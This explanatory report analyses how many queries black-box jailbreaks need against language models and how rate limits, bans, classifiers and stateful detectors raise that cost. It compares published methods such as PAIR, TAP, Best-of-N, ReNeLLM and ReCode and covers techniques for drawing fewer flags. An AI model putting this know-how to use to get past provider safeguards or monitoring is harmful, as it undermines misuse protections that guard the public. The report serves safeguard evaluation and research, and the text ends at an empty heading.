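# How many queries black-box jailbreaks need, and what rate limits and bans add to their cost

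## What an attacker spends to jailbreak a model reached only through its provider

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give an answer its developer meant it to withhold. Most people who use the strongest models reach them through a website, an app, or software that sends text to the provider's application programming interface (API), while the model runs on the provider's computers. Security researchers call this black-box access because the user chooses the inputs and reads the outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does) or its internal computations.

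An attacker with black-box access cannot use the model's weights to work out which wording will succeed, so they have to search for one by trying wordings on the live system and seeing what comes back. Each try is a query, which is a single prompt that the target model answers or the provider's safeguards block. Some papers call this a "target call". Queries cost money and take time, and any query may draw the provider's attention to the account that sent it, so the number an attack needs largely determines who can carry it out.

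### How providers protect a deployed model

Developers use feedback from people or other AI models to train a model to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's language models, describes this refusal training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

Providers therefore put safeguard classifiers around the model, which are now standard for frontier models, the most capable ones on offer. These classifiers are separate models. An input classifier can block a request it judges harmful before the main model processes it, and an output classifier can block a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Some answers look harmless unless they are read alongside the prompt, so *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a classifier that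 checks both together. Anthropic found that running it on all traffic took too much compute. It now screens all traffic with a check on the model's internal activations, which takes very little compute, and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. An attacker facing such a system needs a single prompt that gets past both the refusal training and the classifiers.

An attacker also risks an account ban, which means the provider suspends or closes the account for breaking its usage policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists warnings and, in severe cases, termination among the measures the company may take after investigating a pattern of violations. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that temporarily suspends users who make repeated suspicious requests. If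 the requests continue, the developer warns the user and then bans them, and in sufficiently egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer also uses identity verification (or know-your-customer), which ties an account to a real person or organisation, so that a banned user has difficulty opening another one.

Some providers also use batch-level monitoring to look for suspicious patterns across many queries or accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to catch behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. OpenAI lists offline detection alongside refusals and classifiers, and is stricter with accounts it considers higher risk. Automated jailbreak searches seem a natural target for this monitoring because they tend to produce long runs of similar prompts, most of which fail.

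*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes system safeguards from access safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, are meant to stop someone who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as bans and identity checks, are meant to keep that person off the system. Roughly, system safeguards determine how many queries an attack needs, and access safeguards determine how much trouble the attacker has making them.

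### The attack loop

Some attackers paste in a published jailbreak. When that fails, they have to search, and most automated searches repeat the same loop. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in a form general enough to cover very different methods. The attacker starts with a harmful request, *x*, and a query budget, *B*, which is the largest number of queries the attack may use before it counts as a failure.

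1. **Propose.** The attacker builds a prompt, *p*, intended to get *x* answered. A person may write it, a program may make random changes to an earlier version, or a second language model, the attacker model, may compose it. None of this has to involve the provider.
2. **Send.** The prompt goes to the target model, *T*, which returns an answer, *y* = *T*(*p*), unless a safeguard blocks the exchange. This step uses up one query.
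3. **Judge.** The attacker decides whether *y* fulfils the request. He and colleagues write this as a function *G*(*x*, *y*) that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. In experiments the judge is usually yet another language model, separate from the target.
4. **Revise.** After a failure the attacker changes the prompt, often using whatever the last answer gave away, and sends the new version. The loop stops at the first success or when the budget runs out.

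The share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within *B* queries is its attack success rate at *B*.

Only the sending step has to go through the provider. The attacker can run the other three on their own machines, for instance with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download. Those steps still take computing power. Some methods call the attacker model many times for each prompt they finally send, so two attacks with the same query count can need very different amounts of computing. For this reason, He and colleagues count attacker-model calls separately.

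Researchers measure black-box jailbreaks mainly by the number of queries they use, because every such attack has to query the target, while only some use an attacker model or an automated judge. Attackers can also count queries exactly, whereas outsiders can only estimate the computation inside a closed commercial model. Queries are also the part of an attack that a provider can ration or punish. Ten independent answers requested in one API request count as ten queries.

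Query counts from experiments with a good automatic judge leave out the work of checking whether an answer is any good, because the judge does it almost instantly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the automatic grader supplied to participants in a public contest to break the company's safeguards gave them a tighter feedback loop than a real attacker would have. An attacker can easily tell a refusal from an answer, but a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one to someone without the expertise to check it. Someone who wanted to use a harmful answer could test its quality only by following its instructions, which is slow and difficult.

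### Four costs

**API fees** are the simplest expense to calculate. Providers generally charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word, so long prompts and answers cost more. The total is the number of queries times the average price per query. If queries averaged one cent each, 10,000 would cost $100.

**Time under rate limits** is harder to reduce with money. A rate limit is a cap on the requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. OpenAI's developer guide describes caps per minute and per day on both requests and tokens, and the first cap a customer reaches applies. In the guide's example, a customer limited to 20 requests a minute uses up the allowance with 20 short requests, however few tokens they contain. At that rate, 100,000 queries would take at least 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. OpenAI sets the limits for an organisation and its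 projects, not for each user, so adding colleagues to the same organisation doesn't raise them. Unsuccessful requests also count towards the per-minute limit.

An attacker can save some of this time by spending more. OpenAI automatically moves an organisation to a higher usage tier once it has bought enough credit, and higher tiers generally have higher limits. This helps with attacks that try many unrelated prompts, because the attacker can send those prompts in parallel up to the cap. It may help less when each prompt depends on the previous answer, because the queries must then run one after another, and waiting for each answer may slow the attacker more than the rate limit does.

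**Accounts lost to bans** depend less on the total number of queries than on how many the provider's safeguards flag as suspicious or harmful. This distinction comes from *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), which studied image classifiers and calculated an attack's cost as all its queries times a small base cost, plus its flagged queries times a much larger one. In the paper, the classifier's decision determines whether a query counts as flagged, so a harmless picture can be flagged and a harmful one that gets through counts as non-flagged. Language-model providers may also flag an exchange through offline monitoring well after the answer has gone out, so an attacker cannot be sure that a successful query will stay unflagged.

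A rate limit slows the attacker by a predictable amount and then resets, while a ban stops the attack until the attacker gets another account. How much a ban hinders the attacker therefore depends on how hard accounts are to get, and identity verification can make that harder. Appealing a ban is unlikely to work. Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals from banned users and 1,700 overturned bans between July and December 2025. Those figures cover all policy violations, not just jailbreaking, and don't show how many of those who appealed were innocent.

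**Labour** is the work of finding an idea that might beat the safeguards, writing the code for the loop, and reading answers to see why they fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a strong attack. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, calls this "a pretty rough metric". The hours depend on who is working, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts. They also depend on what is already public, since a published attack that took a specialist days to invent may take only minutes to copy.

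Labour and queries can partly substitute for each other. An expert with a good theory of why a safeguard fails might need only a few dozen queries, while an automated search can run unattended overnight and use thousands. An attack that needs little of one may therefore need a lot of the other, so a query count alone doesn't measure the total cost.

### One request or a whole domain

A jailbreak may work only for the request on which the attacker developed it. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, so the attacker needs to search only once. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a function, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. Many jailbreaks would not meet this definition, if only because some make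 the model's answers noticeably worse, as Anthropic found when testing its classifiers.

An attacker with many questions can use far fewer queries by finding a universal jailbreak than by searching for a separate jailbreak for each question. Suppose a search takes 1,000 queries and the attacker has 50 questions. Separate searches would take 50,000 queries. A universal jailbreak would take 1,000 queries to find and 50 to ask the questions, or 21 per question. Even if finding it took 20,000 queries, the total would be less than half that of the separate searches. A universal jailbreak would also reduce flagged queries and lost accounts, to the extent that they result from failed attempts during the search.

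Davies says the harmful projects his team worries about need many interactions with the model, and a single bad answer does not get anyone very far. An attacker with only one question has little reason to spend extra on a universal jailbreak, but it is probably the only sensible choice for an attacker with several hundred.

Reusing a jailbreak saves queries only until the developer patches it. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme, and updates its models every 24 hours. If an update blocks the jailbreak after ten questions, the 1,000-query search yields ten answers instead of fifty, and the attacker has to search again. Fast patching can therefore raise the number of queries needed per answer even if the first jailbreak is no harder to find.

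A success rate can leave out all the queries used to find a jailbreak. He and colleagues count queries separately for each request, starting when the attack on that request begins. A universal jailbreak that took 10,000 queries to develop, and now works on the first attempt, would therefore have a success rate close to 100% with a limit of one query. That figure fairly reflects how many queries the jailbreak takes to use, but excludes the 10,000 used to develop it.

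An attacker with weight access has a copy of the model's parameters and can run the model on their own hardware. No provider can charge, rate-limit or ban them, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals trained into the model.

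## The 2023 image-filter experiments that counted flagged queries

The case for pricing flagged queries separately comes from research on image filters, the classifiers that websites use to block explicit or other forbidden pictures. An attacker looks for a change to a forbidden picture that gets it past the filter but is too small to affect what a person sees in it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In a decision-based attack, the attacker learns only whether the filter blocks each picture, so they have to search by sending queries, much as someone looking for a black-box jailbreak does.

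The earliest of these attacks, the Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later attacks cut that by a factor of ten to a thousand, and their designers compared them by total queries. Debenedetti and colleagues, who first posted their paper in June 2023, argued that the total is a poor measure of the burden on an attacker because the main expense isn't a fixed fee per query. A website may ban someone who keeps uploading pornography, whereas uploading a selfie carries almost no risk.

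### A separate price for each flag

Written out, the cost formula from the previous section is:

*cost = total queries × base cost + flagged queries × cost per flag*

Every query, flagged or not, incurs the base cost, which covers things like bandwidth, processing and any slowdown the site imposes on heavy users. A flagged query also incurs the cost per flag, which covers penalties such as a suspended account or a blocked internet address. Setting the cost per flag to zero gives the older measure, which depends only on the total number of queries.

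Suppose a query costs one cent and a flag costs $5. An attack that makes 1,000 queries and gets 500 flags costs $2,510. An attack that makes 20,000 queries but gets only 100 flags costs $700, although it is twenty times worse by the older measure of total queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that the base cost of a query and the added cost of a flagged one are hard to estimate and differ between applications. They recommended that researchers report both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that anyone can apply their own costs. In much of their own work, they set the base cost to zero and counted only flagged queries.

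### How often existing attacks set off the filter

The researchers tested attacks on four image classifiers. The first was a standard model that sorts photographs into everyday categories, and they counted a query as flagged if the model still put the picture in its original category. The second separated dogs from everything else, with dogs standing in for forbidden content. The third was an explicit-image filter that other researchers had used to clean a large public dataset. The fourth was a commercial detector that scores pictures from 1 to 5 for explicit content, and they counted a score of 4 or 5 as a flag. They used 500 pictures for each of the first three classifiers and 200 for the commercial detector. They capped each attack at 1,000 flagged queries per picture because they doubted that anyone could make more against a system that monitors queries at all.

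Every existing attack had at least half of its queries flagged, with shares ranging from 50% to 84% on the standard model. The share alone is a poor guide to cost because some attacks need far more queries than others. RayS had 74% of its queries flagged but needed only 328, so it collected 244 flags. HopSkipJump had only 50% flagged, but it needed 3,591 queries to find an equally small change to the image and collected 1,789 flags.

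The shares of flagged queries are high because the attacks search for the boundary where the filter's decision changes. They test images on both sides of that boundary, and the filter flags every image they test on the forbidden side.

### Fewer flags for more queries

Much of the search consists of finding where the filter's decision changes along a line between an accepted picture and the forbidden one. If the line has 1,000 steps, halving the interval each time finds the point in about ten queries, about five of which are flagged. Moving one step at a time from the accepted end draws only one flag but may take 1,000 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues compared this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg to break. With two eggs, which correspond to two flags, about 63 queries are enough.

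The researchers rebuilt several attacks to draw fewer flags, cutting flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The effect on unflagged queries varied enormously. For RayS, they rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4, though one version made 8% fewer unflagged queries than the original while drawing 1.77 times fewer flags. For HopSkipJump, when the researchers measured a change by its overall magnitude across the picture, flags fell by a factor of only 1.56 while unflagged queries rose more than 1,400-fold.

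The original HopSkipJump made 1,752 queries and drew 953 flags. The rebuilt version would draw about 610 flags but make roughly 1.1 million queries, or about 3,300 extra queries for each flag avoided. By the formula, this second trade is worth making only if a flag costs the attacker more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query.

### Twelve accounts or twenty-five

In the paper's test on the commercial detector, the original RayS made 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The rebuilt version made 311 queries, 86 more than the original, but drew only 79 flags, 93 fewer.

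Debenedetti and colleagues converted flags into accounts using a Facebook rule that bars a user from posting for a day after seven violations. An attacker who abandons each account at its seventh flag would need 12 accounts for 79 flags (79 ÷ 7, rounded up) and 25 for 172. Unflagged queries don't add to these totals because neither attack comes near the site's limits on ordinary uploads.

The researchers applied one company's penalties to another company's classifier, and no one lost an account in the experiment. The classifier's owner sells it to customers who expect to send it explicit pictures, and charges the same for every query.

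A one-day restriction is also much milder than a ban. Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, lists a three-day restriction for the eighth strike, seven days for the ninth and 30 days from the tenth. Meta disables the account if violations continue after repeated warnings. An attacker who kept each account until its tenth strike would need about 8 accounts instead of 12 for the rebuilt attack, or 18 instead of 25 for the other, but would have to wait out the shorter restrictions. The rebuilt attack needs about half as many accounts either way, so the ratio between the attacks depends less on when accounts are abandoned than the account numbers do.

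The formula also gives the hundredth flag the same weight as the first. That seems optimistic for the attacker, since a defender who notices a pattern may start looking for related accounts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on attacks like these, called the work a promising first step but objected that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert defenders.

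### A cost ratio inferred from posting rules

Using many more ordinary queries to avoid one flag makes sense only if a flag is worth that many queries to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that one flag is worth 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary queries, which they called an educated guess. They noted that Facebook let users put 1,000 photos in an album and that Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. Twitter suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they took to mean five to ten. They also assumed that setting up accounts was the attacker's main expense and that an attack should take no more than a few days.

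The inference is weak because posting limits show what a site permits, and a site may become suspicious of a user well before they reach the limit. Penalties are also hard to work out from outside. According to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, Meta's Oversight Board found that repeated strikes can lead to temporary suspensions on Facebook but not on Instagram, although Meta owns both.

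Platforms also change their rules. Meta had just relaxed its penalties when the researchers did this work. Fortune reported in February 2023 that the company's earlier policies had been quick to impose month-long blocks. X, formerly Twitter, has since sharply tightened its limits, restricting free accounts to 50 posts a day in May 2026 (PhilSTAR Life, 2026). It also allows unverified accounts 200 replies a day.

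At 2,400 posts a day, an attacker could make 7,200 posts in three days, or roughly 1,000 for each of seven permitted violations. At 50 posts and 200 replies a day, the three-day total falls to 750 posts and replies, or about 107 per violation. The rebuilt HopSkipJump, which needs a ratio above 3,300, might have been worthwhile under the 2023 estimate of roughly 1,000 but clearly would not be at 107. Debenedetti and colleagues thought it might be worthwhile only in some settings. The rebuilt RayS would still be worth using at 107.

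### The 2025 work on intermediate ratios

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, criticised the earlier attacks for treating unflagged queries as free. They described a hypothetical attacker on X who makes a million unflagged queries and 100 flagged ones. At ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. At 2,400 posts per account per day, the unflagged queries use the full daily limit of about 400 accounts, so they make up most of the attacker's cost.

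The figure of 400 assumes the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit. They could instead use 40 accounts for ten days, though a million queries still wouldn't be free.

Salmani and colleagues therefore designed attacks for any ratio between the cost of a flagged query and the cost of an unflagged one. Their search splits the interval in proportion to that ratio, so it halves the interval when the costs are equal and splits it closer to the accepted side as flagged queries become more expensive. They also adjusted the part of the attack that estimates which direction to move in, where attacks like HopSkipJump spend most of their queries.

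They compared how small a change each attack could find within the same query budget, counting each flagged query as several ordinary ones. When a flagged query counted as two or five ordinary ones, their attacks improved only slightly on existing methods. The improvement was substantial when it counted as 100 or 1,000, and they report gains of up to 40% in some settings. Their attacks also beat the rebuilt HopSkipJump when only flagged queries counted, the case Debenedetti and colleagues had designed it for. The million-query figure from 2023 was therefore partly due to shortcomings in the attacks used then.

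### Detecting the search itself

All these calculations assume that the defender judges each picture alone. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) had already described a detector that kept each account's recent queries and compared every new picture with the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the new picture was too similar to them on average, the provider cancelled the account. The researchers set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it, and measured an attack's cost by the number of accounts it lost.

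The Boundary Attack made about 14,700 queries per picture and triggered the detector 288 times. Another attack, NES, made about 325,000 queries and triggered it 6,377 times. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is about the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures. The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues designed to evade the detector still lost 97 accounts per picture. They estimated that avoiding detection altogether would either raise the query fees for one picture from about $20 to about $1,500 or stretch the attack over more than a year, depending on how the provider stored past queries.

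Under this kind of monitoring, a harmless-looking query can count against the attacker because it resembles the previous one. Moving towards the forbidden picture in tiny steps gets fewer queries flagged, but it requires long runs of nearly identical pictures, which the detector is designed to catch. If it caught the rebuilt HopSkipJump at the same rate of one in 51 queries, the attacker would lose more than 20,000 accounts over the attack's 1.1 million queries. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that their measure left out such defences.

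*Blacklight* (2020) extended the comparison to all of a model's traffic, so spreading an attack over many accounts would not hide it. It rejected similar queries instead of banning the accounts that sent them. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) built attacks that adapted to the detector's responses and raised success rates against four such detectors, including Blacklight, to almost 100% on several datasets.

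False alarms were another problem. In tests reported in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), Blacklight flagged every sequence of highly similar pictures, including innocent ones. Retuning it to raise fewer false alarms made it miss more attacks. The paper's own detector, which adds a second check after the similarity test, raised no false alarms in the same tests and caught attacks about as well.

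### From image filters to language models

Counting flagged queries separately also works well for jailbreaks. A jailbreak study that reports only total queries leaves out the cost of flagged ones, which may be the larger expense. That omission would matter for the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), which draws many flags and whose only feedback is whether a classifier flagged each query.

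The method for saving flags carries over to text much less easily. An attacker can blend two images in any proportion and move from one to the other in steps too small to see, but changing a single word of a request may change its meaning or have no effect at all. Salmani and colleagues suggest that their search might improve jailbreak attacks, but they name as an obstacle the fact that text is discrete.

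An image attacker succeeds once a picture gets past the filter, because that picture is what they wanted to post, whereas a prompt that gets past a safeguard classifier still has to get a usable answer out of the model. The image attacker can also count flags exactly, because each flag is the filter's verdict. Offline monitoring may make an exact count impossible for someone attacking a language model, or for a researcher testing one from outside.

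The ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 doesn't apply to language models, because it came from rules for people posting photographs, and AI providers have their own limits and grounds for banning accounts. Similarity detection would also need new tests on text, since *Blacklight* covered only images and left language to future work. False alarms could well be more common with text, because plenty of legitimate software sends a model the same instructions thousands of times a day with only a name or a paragraph changed.

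## Eleven attack methods compared at the same number of queries

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites each prompt based on the target's last refusal. Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR often needed fewer than twenty prompts per request. GCG, the leading automated method at the time, tries about 256,000 prompts per request and requires a copy of the target's weights.

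PAIR ran 30 short searches for each request, with at most three prompts per search, so an attack could use up to 90 queries. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on 48% of requests and took 23.7 queries on average, counting only the successes. Each failed attack used 90 queries, and including those brings the total to about 121 queries per success. Leaving out failures is more misleading for a model that resists most attacks. Against Claude Instant 1.2, PAIR succeeded on only three of 100 requests. Those three took 13.7 queries on average, a figure that makes Claude look easier to break than GPT-4. With the 97 failures included, PAIR used about 2,900 queries per success.

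*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a method called TAP. At each step, the attacker model writes several variations, an evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the original request, and the rest go to the target. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of 50 requests with an average of 16.2 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 78% with an average of 40.3. Much of the reduction in queries came from the discarding step. In a test on GPT-4 Turbo, removing that step raised the average from 22.5 queries to 55.4. The discarded prompts still required calls to the attacker and evaluator models, which the query count excludes.

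### The same budget for every attack

PAIR and TAP came with different query limits, and most later methods added their own targets, requests and judges. In August 2026, He and colleagues published results for 11 methods under a common protocol, Fair-ASR. It gives every attack the same budget, *B*, and reports the success rate at *B* together with the average number of queries:

*average queries = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ n*

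Here *n* is the number of harmful requests, and for each request *c* is the number of queries up to and including the first success, or *B* if the attack never succeeds. Refused and blocked queries count, as do any that a method uses to warm up. Each prompt to the target starts a new conversation, so the protocol doesn't yet cover attacks that build up over several turns.

He and colleagues set *B* at 100 and tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They took 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, both public collections of harmful requests. For every method that needs an attacker model, they used the same small one, Qwen2.5-7B. They used Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, to judge the answers.

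Three of the methods are sets of hand-written templates, and seven use an attacker model. The other, Best-of-N, sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works. The table shows the HarmBench results, and its fourth column is the third divided by the second.

| Method | Success rate, GPT-4o | Average queries, GPT-4o | Queries per success, GPT-4o | Success rate, mean of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
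| ReNeLLM | 98.5% | 3.8 | 4 | 98.7% |
| CipherChat (5 templates) | 96.0% | not reported | at most 5 | 88.5% |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 89.0% | not reported | at most 9 | 90.7% |
| DeepInception (8 templates) | 34.0% | not reported | at most 24 | 24.1% |
| TAP | 85.0% | 27.5 | 32 | 70.3% |
| PAIR | 78.5% | 29.2 | 37 | 60.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 72.5% | 44.0 | 61 | 61.7% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 63.0% | 63.0 | 100 | 65.9% |
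| Best-of-N | 54.5% | 64.2 | 118 | 81.3% |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 82.6 | 280 | 27.7% |
| GPTFuzzer | 15.0% | 88.1 | 587 | 43.7% |

ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and embeds it in a different task, did best by a wide margin. Two of the three template sets beat most of the automated methods, but their query counts don't include the work of writing the templates.

The ranking of the other methods depends on how many queries are allowed. On the smaller Llama model, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five queries and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 queries, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. TAP's early lead was 34 of the 200 requests and Best-of-N's final lead only nine, and He and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences at a single query limit. But Best-of-N also overtook TAP in the averages over all five models on JailbreakBench. The two were level at 59.6% with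 30 queries, and by 100 queries Best-of-N led by 78.6% to 71.6%. PAIR's rank changed even more, from last of eight methods with one query to third with five and sixth with 100.

An attacker who expects to lose an account after a few attempts would therefore choose a different method from one who can keep querying. The choice also depends on the target model. On GPT-4o, TAP was still about 30 percentage points ahead of Best-of-N at 100 queries.

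### Cost per success

An attacker with many requests needs to know how many queries each usable answer will take, including those used on requests that never work. This is the average number of queries per request divided by the success rate. For PAIR on GPT-4o, it is 29.2 ÷ 0.785, or about 37. It is about 118 for Best-of-N and about 4 for ReNeLLM.

The ranking doesn't carry over to other models. Against the larger gpt-oss model, Best-of-N needed about 86 queries per success, PAIR about 258 and TAP about 381. Best-of-N needed about three times as many queries as PAIR on GPT-4o, but only about a third as many on gpt-oss. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models' very uniform refusals gave AutoDAN-Turbo little information for revising its prompts. The same may be true of PAIR and TAP, which also revise their prompts after each answer.

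Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used the same ratio to measure a defence. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 model to reason about the user's intentions before answering, then attacked it with AutoDAN-Turbo, allowing ten attempts per request. The average number of attempts more than doubled, from 3.5 to 8.0, while the success rate fell from 90.8% to 38.3%. Together, these changes raised the number of attempts per success more than fivefold, from about 3.9 to 20.9.

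The ratio also depends on when the attacker gives up. PAIR's failures on GPT-4o account for 21.5 of its 29.2 average queries, and its successes took fewer than ten queries on average. An attacker who gave up well before 100 queries would lose some late successes but could use fewer queries per success.

He and colleagues repeated the tests with a different attacker model, Mistral-7B, but some of the averages from that run are inconsistent with their rule of counting every failed attack as using the full query budget. TAP failed on 29% of JailbreakBench requests against GPT-4o, which alone should bring the average to at least 29 queries, but the reported figure is 18.1. Presumably some failed attacks ended early and weren't counted as using the full budget. The HarmBench figures in the table above pass this check.

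### Calls the provider never sees

ReNeLLM saves target queries by rejecting and rewriting a draft, sometimes several times, before sending anything to the target. To reach 60% success on the smaller Llama model, it needed one query per request and an average of 17.5 attacker-model calls, while PAIR needed a budget of 13 queries and 7.1 calls. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed four queries and about 30 attacker-model calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 queries and about 20 calls. PAIR did not reach 90% within 100 queries.

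Most attackers would probably accept ReNeLLM's side of this tradeoff, because a model as small as Qwen2.5-7B is cheap to run and the provider never has to see the rejected drafts. Reporting only the total computation would hide the tradeoff.

### Results on newer models

The attacks succeed much less often on later models. He et al. ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 queries for each JailbreakBench request and GPT-4o as the judge. ReNeLLM succeeded on 31%, 54% and 21% of requests respectively, TAP on 50%, 12% and 43%, and Best-of-N on 7%, 2% and 12%. The newer models' defences explain only part of the drop, because the query limit, requests and judge all differ from those in the main table.

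ReCode, He and colleagues' new combination of old techniques, recovered much of the loss. Its success rate was 85% on GPT-5, 80% on Gemini and 46% on Claude. On GPT-5 it used 7.2 queries on average, or about 8.5 per success.

The Claude test also recorded how many queries were blocked, which is rare. ReCode sent 1,580 queries and succeeded 46 times, and the interface reported that a content filter had stopped 40.4% of the queries. ReCode therefore needed about 34 queries per success, of which about 14 were blocked. A variant with one step removed had 57 successes from 1,198 queries, or about 21 queries per success, of which about three were blocked. Blocked queries per success fell by a much larger proportion than total queries per success. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted researchers to report this kind of difference for image filters.

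*Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on three smaller commercial models, using 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection from 2023. Its method, JSB, uses a judge that scores several qualities of an answer separately, which gives the attacker model more information than a single verdict would. With ten queries per request, JSB succeeded on 78% of requests against GPT-4.1 mini and 66% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only 19% against Claude Haiku 5.5. On Haiku, TAP succeeded on 15% and PAIR on 2%.

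Extra queries helped most against Claude Haiku 5.5, the resistant model. Increasing the number of queries from five to 40 raised JSB's success rate on it from 14% to 31%, and TAP reached 25% with 40 queries. On five open-weight models, going from ten queries to 40 added only 2.4 percentage points to JSB's average success rate of 84.4%, presumably because JSB had already succeeded on most of the requests it could.

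The gain on Haiku took many more queries. If every unsuccessful attack ran to its limit, the first five queries on each request would yield one success per 32 to 36 queries sent, and the next 35 would yield one per 143 to 177. The attacks may have used fewer queries than this, because JSB stops as soon as its own judge rates a response a success, even if the separate judge that scores the results does not. Even so, each later success probably took several times as many queries as an early one.

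Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested lightweight commercial models but no larger flagships, so their results can't show how much a larger budget would help against a provider's strongest model.

### Why published counts disagree

Researchers report widely different query counts even for PAIR on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, partly because they count different calls. Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026) include calls to the attacker model in *Break Me If You Can*, while the other three groups in this table leave them out.

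| Source | Target | Success rate | Reported count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | Target queries, successes only |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | 78.5% | 29.2 | Target queries, failures counted as 100 |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | Target queries, averaged over all requests |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | GPT-4o | 74.6% | 48.6 | Target and attacker-model calls per success |

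PAIR calls its attacker model once for each prompt it sends to the target, so target queries probably make up about half of the last figure. That half would be close to the 23.7 at the top of the table, although the two groups attacked different models with different requests.

Including judge calls can change a count even more. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that their own attack averages 7.9 calls per success across 11 models. Adding calls to one judge raises the estimate to about 41, and adding calls to all three judges they used raises it to about 104. They also describe the 7.9 inconsistently, in one place as including calls that repair badly formatted answers and in another as target queries alone.

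Each of these conventions is valid for a different purpose. Estimating the risk of a ban requires counting all queries to the target, including those from failed attempts. The attacker's total cost also includes calls to the attacker and judge models, which need to be priced separately because a call to a small open-weight model may cost far less than a query to a commercial one.

Even with identical counting rules, the attacker model can change the result. When Tan and colleagues replaced the attacker model Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna-13B, TAP's success rate within ten queries on one open-weight target fell from 76% to 32%, while JSB's fell only from 86% to 78%. A published query count therefore depends on both the method and the attacker model, and an old method may need fewer queries with a newer attacker model.

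### A success rate that discounts slow attacks

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed in October 2026 to put speed and success into one number. They start from the observation that each additional query gives the provider another opportunity to detect the attack. Every request gets a score:

*score = max(0, S − c × (K ÷ N)²)*

*S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *K* is the number of queries after the first, and *N* is the maximum number of additional queries. Menon and Cheng set the penalty, *c*, at 0.2. A success on the first query scores 1. With 20 additional queries allowed, a success after 10 of them scores 0.95 and a success after all 20 scores 0.8. The step-discounted success rate is the average score over all requests.

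They tested it on three open-weight models with about seven billion parameters each. PAIR's ordinary success rates of 17%, 31% and 60% fell to 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each is exactly 0.8 times the original, so every success took the full penalty. Menon and Cheng confirm that PAIR used all 20 of its iterations, so the discounted rates don't show which successes it could have found early.

GCG lost less, between 7.0 and 8.7 percentage points from success rates of 46% to 54%. But GCG also ran to its full limit of 250 iterations, and Menon and Cheng counted only the iterations up to the one that produced its best prompt. If they had counted all 250, its rates would have shrunk by the same 20% as PAIR's. They suggest that an iteration of PAIR uses more resources than one of GCG, but the formula doesn't account for the resources used per iteration. The difference in how they counted iterations seems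 a simpler explanation.

The score is also hard to compare between attacks with different query limits. A success on the last of 20 queries and a success on the last of 250 both score 0.8, though the second attack gave the provider far more chances to notice it. Failed attacks score zero however many queries they used. The number of queries per success avoids both problems and lets readers decide how much a query matters.

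### Judges and benchmark requests

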